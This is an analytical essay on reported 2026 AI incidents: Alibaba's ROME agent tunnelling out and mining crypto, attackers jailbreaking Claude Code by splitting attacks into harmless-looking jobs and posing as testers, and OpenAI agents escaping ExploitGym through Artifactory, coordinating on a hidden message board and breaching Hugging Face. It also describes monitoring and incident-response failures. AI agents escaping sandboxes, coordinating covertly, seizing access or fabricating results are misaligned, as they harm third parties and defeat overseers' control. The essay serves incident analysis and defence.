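The post is hard to reconcile with *Let It Flow*, which describes a tunnel to an external address, behaviour "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" and real mining on GPUs. The post mentions no tunnel, and it describes a single task, whereas the alerts recurred over multiple runs. The post may cover only one of several episodes. If not, at least one of the accounts is wrong on a basic fact.

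It is also unclear which model was involved. Section 3.1.4 refers to "the agent" and attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but the section is in a chapter on preparing training data and begins with the team generating example runs. The authors say elsewhere that they used stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude, to produce such runs for ROME to learn from. This led readers online to ask whether one of those models had done the mining before ROME's own reinforcement learning began.

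The claim that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour needs separate evidence. Mining does not obviously help an agent pass the software tests that determine its score. The team could have tested the claim by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after this stage of training, but Section 3.1.4 reports no such comparison. If the earlier version had mined just as often, reinforcement learning would not be the cause.

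The authors also do not explain how the tunnel got out. Their sandbox system controls outbound connections with separate rules for each sandbox. The rules may have been missing or wrong, or the traffic may have started somewhere they did not apply. A security engineer would want to close this gap regardless of who opened the tunnel. The remedies in section 3.1.4 are all new training data and tests meant to teach the model safer behaviour, which would not stop an intruder or a malicious package from using the same gap.

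### How news reports hardened the claim

The passage reached a wide audience in March 2026, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, pointed it out on X. Axios's headline, "This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto", presented the incident as an escape, although the article also described the mining as an attempt. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions.

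Other reports gave the agent a motive. The authors had called the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". This could mean simply that it was a by-product of using tools, or it could refer to instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will seek the same useful things, such as money and computing power. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) took the stronger reading, saying that the agent had "apparently decided on its own" that more resources would help with its tasks. Section 3.1.4 does not quote any such reasoning from the agent.

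Two days later Noda (2026), in *Alibaba's ROME AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox and Started Mining Crypto*, dropped the word "apparently", writing that "No hacker broke in" and that the agent had simply worked out that money and computing power were useful. The researchers had set aside the possibility of a break-in on evidence they did not publish, and readers could now dismiss it altogether. A commentator quoted by MEXC called the case the first instance of instrumental convergence "happening in production", although the alerts came from training servers.

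Coverage of the paper also contained smaller errors. Grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels* added access to financial services, which section 3.1.4 does not mention. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* said that the behaviour had not appeared during training. The paper said only that the first warning came from the firewall and not from the training curves. Live Science was more careful than most about motive, saying that ROME had made no conscious decision and that the trigger for the mining was unclear.

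OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, then repeated the claim as fact in a summary marked as AI-generated. The entry's explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and service outages, but not ROME. In October, InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, still repeated the original story without the later explanation. These reports don't independently confirm the claim, because they all rely on the same section of one technical report.

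### What machine-learning practitioners know about security

Surveys and interviews suggest that many people who build machine-learning systems have had little security training, though the evidence is indirect. An early study, by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues in 2021, is titled "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems", after a participant's remark. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners in that study rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the attacks the researchers listed. One of these was poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample as 72 participants and notes the study's conclusion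 that practitioners put functionality before security.

Kakkad and colleagues also summarise three other studies:

- Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems.
- Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified lack of exposure to attacks on these systems, and to the related tools, as a main obstacle to awareness.
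- Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies and found that practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats.

The finding about incident responders matters for cases like ROME. A security team that had never worked with agents might have made a different mistake with the alerts, such as searching at length for an intruder who did not exist.

In their own survey, Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on machine learning. Concern was associated with a background in security but not in machine learning. The *p*-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, were 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the matching measures of machine-learning background. The difference between the two sets of results is very small for a sample of 12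 people, some of whom the researchers recruited at a cybersecurity conference. The researchers report six such tests. A standard correction for six tests would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither security result would meet it.

These studies mainly concern attacks on models, and most participants probably did not work at leading AI labs. None of them measured whether machine-learning researchers can tell who opened a connection from firewall alerts and process records. A direct test would give researchers and incident responders the same logs, with a cause planted by the organisers, and compare how often each group identified the cause and how confident they were when they got it wrong.

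## Why did security practitioners dispute Anthropic's espionage report?

The researchers who interpreted the ROME alerts were model trainers, but Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign came from its Threat Intelligence team, whose job is to investigate attackers. Many security practitioners still found the report unconvincing. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published striking conclusions with little of the evidence behind them.

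### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". By its account, they used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

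In one example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw that let it make the target's server send requests on its behalf, and wrote code to exploit the flaw. A human approved the attack, and Claude broke in and began listing internal services. In another, Claude entered a database with stolen credentials, copied password hashes, created a backdoor account and sorted the data by intelligence value. A human then approved which data to take.

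Anthropic wrote that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work and based this figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It also described the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report contains no evidence for this. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution in the accompanying blog post, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *AI as Cyberattacker*.

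Anthropic also wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of successful intrusions, but didn't explain how. It admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so a transcript in which Claude reports a break-in is poor evidence that one took place. Confirmation from the organisations Anthropic notified, or stolen data passing through Claude, would be much better evidence, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic had either.

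### The 80–90% figure

The percentage depends on what counts as work. The report applied it to "tactical" work, but the blog post applied it to the whole campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the Threat Intelligence team, told the news site CyberScoop that humans built the framework and that this was the hardest part. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also counts at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

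Counting the work of building the framework could make Claude's share of the campaign much smaller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacks took 1,000 hours of work and Claude did 850 of them, or 85%. If people had spent another 500 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the whole campaign would be 57%.

Anthropic's two examples allow a rough check of the narrower claim that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In the first, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and the human for 2–10 minutes. In the second, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and the human for 5–20 minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99% in both, so the claim is believable if time is the measure.

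However, Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude. If an operator spent an afternoon testing stolen passwords with another tool, Anthropic's records would show only a gap between requests. Anthropic also wrote that because Claude made up some results, the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully. That seems hard to do in ten minutes, so Anthropic's estimate of human effort may be too low.

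Anthropic also inferred too much from its other measurements. It argued that the speed of the requests "proves" the use of an autonomous model. Speed shows that software was sending the requests, but not whether Claude or the humans' framework decided what to do next. Anthropic also took the fact that Claude received much more data than it wrote as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human. A model that reads a large database and writes a short summary for a human would produce the same pattern, and the database example ends with such a summary.

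The blog post also contained an error about the attack's speed. An early version put it at "thousands of requests per second", a figure repeated by the link blog skybrian and by LexisNexis (2025). By November 14, the day after publication, Fortune (2025) was quoting a new version with thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. Anthropic was right to correct the figure, but it was the main evidence that no human team could have worked that fast, and an investigator who knew the logs should have caught the error before publication.

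Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, disputed the percentage for a different reason. In remarks to Ars Technica, repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users could not get the same results. He confused Claude's share of the work with its success rate. If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers broke into only 13–17% of their targets. They also had to deal with false results, as other users do, and Anthropic explained how they avoided refusals. Tentler's wider doubt, that attackers could get such work out of a model at all, looks much weaker after the events of 2026.

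Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks and asked more useful questions. She wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated and how often humans had stepped in. Anthropic partly answered the last question in its blog post, where it put human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It published no prompts, code samples or counts of failed attempts that would let others work out the rest.

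Klein's description was more modest than the report's. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator. Mick Baccio, a security adviser at the software company Splunk, took a similar view in *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*, writing that the attackers had treated the model "like a junior operator". If Anthropic had led with Klein's version, practitioners would probably have disputed its claims about autonomy less.

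### Missing indicators and ordinary tools

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the November 2025 report had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques in it. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont and the analyst Jeremy Kirk found the report odd, and had thought the same of Anthropic's August 2025 report on a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks.

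According to The Stack, an offensive security specialist called djnn said such a report would normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and recommendations for defenders. djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network.

These complaints are accurate. The report has no indicators of compromise, and although Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools, it did not name any of them. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore could not find out whether the same group had attacked them.

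Beaumont's two points conflict slightly. If the attackers used common tools, existing alarms should catch them, and the tools' file fingerprints would add little because legitimate testers run the same programs. Other indicators would still have been useful. The attackers had machines for running commands remotely and servers that received a signal when an exploit worked, and they created a backdoor account. Defenders could have searched their logs for those machines' addresses or the account's name.

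Anthropic did not dispute that the tools were ordinary. It considered this the main lesson, because it meant that groups with fewer resources could mount similar attacks by combining existing tools. This argument is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated" harder to justify.

The report's defenders pointed out that an AI lab sees prompts but not victims' networks, as Anthropic had acknowledged. That limit explains why Anthropic could not fully describe the damage, but not why it published no indicators. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public.

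There can be good reasons to share such details only privately, since publishing an address shows the attackers what investigators know, and some details could identify a victim that needs confidentiality. But private sharing doesn't help a chemical company that has no agreement with Anthropic. Murray noted that CISA and partner agencies in other countries had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese state-sponsored campaign, so a state's involvement does not by itself rule out publication.

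The research firm Forrester defended Anthropic in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, arguing that AI companies are not security vendors and that critics should not expect their reports to match those of the best security vendors. Forrester also argues that only AI companies can see how attackers use their models, and that security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may miss real warnings. It concedes that the reports are also marketing.

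This is a good argument for reading the report and forgiving its unfamiliar format, but it is less convincing as an excuse for missing evidence. A claim requires the same evidence whatever kind of company makes it. Anthropic had accused a government of sponsoring espionage, and security vendors usually support such accusations with technical detail.

Two other reports from the previous month show that Anthropic could have disclosed more. OpenAI had matched attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques. The security firm Volexity had published techniques and indicators for a group it believed was linked to China and was using language models. Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of a model, but explained that it based its belief on the group's nonsensical decisions, speed and varied campaigns. As a security firm, Volexity may have had a better view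 of victims' networks, but Anthropic could have explained its reasoning in the same way.

### The attribution to China

After publication, Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence missing from the report. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not share.

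The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the best of this evidence, since unrelated groups are unlikely to share a private server by accident. But Klein did not name a server or an earlier group, so nobody outside Anthropic could check it. The working hours and the holiday suggest where the operators lived but do not show who paid them, and a careful attacker could imitate that schedule. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

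Some experts doubted the attribution because a Chinese state group would have little reason to use an American model that its maker monitors. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that in the attackers' place she would have built something in-house, and suggested that they had wanted Washington to notice. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's attackers needed Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. The use of an American model is weak evidence against Anthropic's attribution, because OpenAI had already reported that suspected Chinese attackers were using its models. Attackers may choose the tool that works best and accept the risk of a ban.

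### Anthropic's motives

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so it also had an interest in the matter.

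The report gives some support to the marketing charge. Anthropic ended it by advising security teams to try AI for defence, and called Claude's abilities "crucial" for that purpose. It also suggested that its findings "likely" applied to other companies' leading models, although it could see only its own. But Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented results, which a company interested only in advertising would probably have left out. There is less support for LeCun's charge, because Anthropic called for better safeguards and more information sharing but did not propose restrictions on open models.

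Anthropic's record gave practitioners another reason for suspicion. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of security, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and its patch. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. This episode and a commercial motive both made specialists less likely to accept the 2025 report's claims on trust, though neither shows that the report was false.

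### Later confirmation

SC Media noted when the report came out that victims and governments may need time before they publicly confirm an attack. No victim or government agency appears to have published independent confirmation of the campaign since then.

US officials repeated Anthropic's claims. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its account of the campaign from the company's report. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious description of its autonomy than Anthropic's. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, appeared at the hearing on December 17. In the witness disclosure form, Graham (2025) described the campaign as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party.

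The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that many security teams use. The entry lists more than 20 techniques, which provides some of the structure that djnn had found lacking. But every technique cites the same reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. MITRE also chose a weaker attribution than Anthropic did, "likely China nexus", which does not say that the state sponsored the group.

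Some retellings introduced errors. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and got into a few. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, accepted the campaign as "something that actually happened". But his *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described the targets as American, whereas Anthropic had said they were in several countries.

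### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major account of hacking with Claude, in September 2026, met many of the earlier objections. The table compares what each report contains.

| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | Provided for five of the six hacking groups that have a GTG number |
| Attribution | Chinese state sponsorship, with no reasons | Languages, aliases, targets and methods; agreement with public reporting in the Russian case |
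| Claude's role | 80–90% of tactical work | Several levels of autonomy, with groups as examples of each; no overall percentage |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" of roughly 30 targets | More specific in some cases, such as at least 14 of 42 targets for one hacktivist |
| Victims' names | None | None |
| Outside corroboration of an attack | None | A Microsoft report on the Russian group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks |

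Security experts largely applauded Anthropic's 2026 report, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). The Threat Intelligence team was responsible for both this report and the disputed 2025 report, so having a dedicated team was not enough to satisfy outside specialists in 2025. The clearest difference was that in 2026 Anthropic published much more of what the team knew.

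The Microsoft report is especially valuable because Microsoft could study the attacks without relying on Anthropic's records. Martin notes that Microsoft linked the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's attribution could still be wrong, but in this case readers can compare two investigations.

GTG-10007, the case most like GTG-1002, is the only group without indicators. Its Chinese-speaking operators ran teams of AI agents in parallel and targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Anthropic was more careful about attribution than it was with GTG-1002. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. It called the operation espionage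 and noted that some of the material collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it did not claim state sponsorship.

Anthropic also later called the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is weaker than its earlier "high confidence", and Anthropic did not explain the change. The wording may only reflect the report's style, since Anthropic used "suspected" for other state-linked groups.

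Claude's contribution remains hard to check. In one theft from a software company's customers, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". It did not explain how it made this estimate, and it had explained too little about the earlier 80–90% figure. Anthropic has also described a risk score for malicious accounts, from 0 to 100, that includes "the model's contribution to the requested harm", but the score ranks accounts by danger and does not measure how much of an attack the model carried out.

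Martin also points out that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical, so readers can't use them to judge how common such attacks are or what share its investigators catch.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried that hostile coverage would discourage companies from disclosing misuse. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote. The risk is real, because most of these disclosures are voluntary and without them the public would not know about many of the cases. Anthropic, however, was harshly criticized for publishing too little evidence and published considerably more the following year.

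## What did OpenAI's responders notice before the Hugging Face breach, and why did the tests continue?

In the summer of 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders traced a security alert to the test the models were taking. They worked out roughly what the models were doing and advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on August 26, 2026. It had run ExploitGym with some safeguards off. In this cyber evaluation, a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The models got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the test environment and could reach the internet. They then searched for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

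OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. The lesson from each depends on whether the staff didn't know enough, didn't tell the right people, or didn't have the authority to act.

### A sighting in late May

The behaviour began in training on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, creating a message board. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to access the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

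That team had the most important facts more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain how it interpreted the activity, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped a training run. The only certain failure was in communication, because in early July the leaders handling an incident on the same server still did not know about the message board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 28, contained a chapter on detecting, sorting and responding to incidents. But these procedures only help once somebody recognizes an event as an incident. Forbidden internet access would have qualified as one under NIST's definition.

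It is harder to establish whether any employee had warned of something like the Hugging Face breach. In late July, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* mentioned alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI has since confirmed that a team saw early signs, but the team may not have told a superior that they were dangerous. OpenAI's account includes neither a dated message nor a reply to one, which together would settle the question.

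### The June 27 decision

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", or stepping stone to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders did competent work up to that last step. The alarm went off, and they found the right source and recognised the message board. But they don't seem to have understood how serious it was. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. The most likely reason is that a port sweep looks alarming on an office network but normal in a test that asks models to hack. Artifactory, however, was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and not a target in the test. The message board also meant that agents were sharing discoveries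 when OpenAI had intended them to work alone, so the researchers had reason to distrust the scores even if they saw no danger.

The responders also may not have searched widely enough. On the evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI does not say whether the June 27 responders checked the server's list of accounts. Their advice is very hard to explain if they checked and found the new accounts, and if they didn't check, they did not do the wider search that NIST recommends.

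It is also unclear who made the decision. The on-call staff may have had the power to stop the run and chosen not to, or they may have been advising researchers who had the final say. June 27 was a Saturday, so they may have had few colleagues to consult, though OpenAI does not mention this.

The advice was a poor bet even if a breach seemed unlikely. Suppose that stopping the run would have delayed work by one day and a breach would delay it by 30. Stopping is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance, or about 3%, of preventing a breach. These numbers are illustrative, but 30 days is a reasonable guess, because OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

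Many readers will have missed the June 27 decision, because OpenAI put it in the body of its technical report but left it out of the report's table of key events. It is also missing from the shorter post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), whose timeline skips from June 26 to July 4. But OpenAI was franker about responsibility in the post, where it wrote that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, rather than "could" have, as it wrote in the report.

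### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6, OpenAI had blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed a shared login from new research runs, and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer.

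In an ordinary break-in, this would have been a sound response. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Other responders at the company had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information did not reach them. The preserved storage probably also held the messages, so somebody could have learned about the board by reading them, even without a handover from the June team.

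The leaders thought the problem was a compromised server, so they repaired it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board using a different method. OpenAI notes that the model behind them had been in training while the first board existed. Responders who remove a human intruder can hope he won't get back in, but OpenAI let these agents, which had already practised, back in each time it started a run.

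The repair closed one hole, but Artifactory could still reach the internet. After July 20, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment and at first blocked all outbound traffic from the environment. Security engineers would consider this a much more complete fix. OpenAI could have done the same on July 5, though its researchers would have lost a convenient way to supply software to their agents.

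OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what evidence that person asked for. The logs also record three attempts to reach outside addresses, which the rebuilt server rejected on July 6, the day before the cyber evaluations resumed. The rejections could have meant that the new blocks were working, or that something was still trying to get out. OpenAI does not say whether anybody noticed the attempts at the time.

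### The breach and the second alert

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Nobody at OpenAI saw it happen. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. A page would have helped only if whoever received it had reacted differently from the responders of June 27.

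Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in over a weekend and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data, but the software blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this enquiry under July 16.

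On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory accounts. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. OpenAI writes that it stopped the active evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert". Its table of events shows that the agents were still active four and three-quarter hours after that alert.

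The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, almost by accident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

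### Unheeded experts or an ordinary failure?

The blogger Alderson has argued that AI labs can hire security experts but may not heed them. The June 27 decision doesn't fit this well, because the run continued in line with the on-call responders' advice. The responders evidently had some authority, since on July 5 they took offline a server that many research runs relied on. If OpenAI ignored anyone, it was probably the team that saw the activity in late May, but outsiders don't know whether that team asked for anything.

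It is more plausible that responders may hesitate to recommend a pause if they know their company prizes speed, even when no manager has ever overruled them. In its first account of the breach, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests it had previously given more weight to speed. But there is no direct evidence that such pressure influenced the advice on June 27.

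Another commentator, Marius Horatau, considers the breach an ordinary security failure, and a lot supports this view. Many research runs shared a single login. A server inside a supposedly isolated network had a route out of it. Nobody worked out what was happening from two alerts, eight days apart, involving the same server. OpenAI then restarted its tests before it understood the cause. OpenAI has a partial excuse because it did not know about the flaws in Artifactory beforehand, but the agents built their first message board with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

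After OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, blamed a combination of fast-improving models and things the company could do better (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour. They report that many security experts believe basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents.

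Horatau's explanation does not account for the agents' persistence, however. OpenAI found that the rate at which the model probed its surroundings rose during one of the training runs that produced it, because runs that succeeded in this way earned rewards. ExploitGym then gave it a strong reason to do the same. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the people who created the test had said that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

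(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An evaluations specialist could have told the responders that agents given an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget would probably keep looking for another way to get the answer. Someone trained to investigate break-ins would have no particular reason to know this.

OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. This is a weak excuse for June 27, when responders readily described the activity in security terms. It is more convincing for July 5, when the security leaders dealt properly with the compromised server, a problem in their own field, but overlooked the agents' cooperation, which an alignment researcher might have noticed. Even then, OpenAI could have paused the tests before deciding which department was responsible for the problem.

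### How the two companies' reports compare

Hugging Face followed its July 16 disclosure with a detailed technical timeline, to which OpenAI contributed. The timeline is 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's investigators used the agent's logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

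Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

The two companies' timelines agree where they overlap. Hugging Face estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI dates the first leak of information from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on July 11, 2.4 days before the last action Hugging Face recovered. The companies had already shared evidence, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, but either could have contradicted the other.

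The table compares their accounts using the checklist for incident reports.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Vague on July 16; later exact to the minute | Exact to the minute from April 20, but the table of events omits the late-May sighting and the June 27 alert |
| Extent | Some internal datasets, several credentials and several clusters of machines | 41 servers and four private collections of code at Hugging Face; some use of other services |
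| Affected parties | Itself; on July 16 it was still checking for effects on partners and customers | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud platform Modal; a user of one unnamed organisation |
| Root cause | Two weaknesses in how it processed datasets | Flaws in Artifactory, weak isolation, and training that rewarded cheating; no reason for the June 27 advice |
| Evidence against other causes | Logs that pointed to an autonomous agent; attacker unknown on July 16 | Credentials, a server address and a storage account that appeared in both investigations |
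| Indicators of compromise | Extracted from the logs, but absent from the July 16 disclosure | A few, such as the names of two administrator accounts |
| Confidence | A plain statement that it did not know which model the attacker used | Some results marked as preliminary, but no consistent scale |
| Remedies | Mostly complete by July 16; no owners | A long list; few deadlines and no named owners |
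| Refutable claims | Its published software packages were clean | No effect on customer data |

The missing indicators of compromise matter less here than in Anthropic's espionage report. OpenAI had identified the attacker as its own models and shut them down, so other defenders had less need to search for traces of the same attacker.

Hugging Face's timeline is the better source on what the agents did to its machines, but only OpenAI could explain the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's account is uneven. It gives the minute at which an agent created an administrator account, but only one sentence on why a hacking test continued after responders had found it using OpenAI's infrastructure in unintended ways.

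The August report was still far better than OpenAI's first account. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but the post omitted the related activity that responders had investigated on June 27 and July 5. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, calling the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He also pressed the company to release details for others to study. By late August, OpenAI had published a great many details, CrowdStrike had validated key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published a separate study of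 the models' behaviour.

### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's most important reform makes pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI set out this rule on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, along with rules on which runs it must monitor. It estimated the extra computing required at roughly 20%.

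According to the technical report, monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and severe cases page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI also promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides to pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These promises address the two decisions its account explains least clearly, the advice on June 27 and the restart on July 7.

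The 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome. A strict reading would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed on June 27 that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out how to grade alerts by severity. OpenAI also presented the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, whereas the June 27 alert came from a network tool. And a responder who expects a hacking test to produce port sweeps might still dismiss one as a false alarm. OpenAI plans to escalate alerts that involve attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents. The June 27 activity included both, so similar activity should be escalated in future if these triggers apply to every kind of alert.

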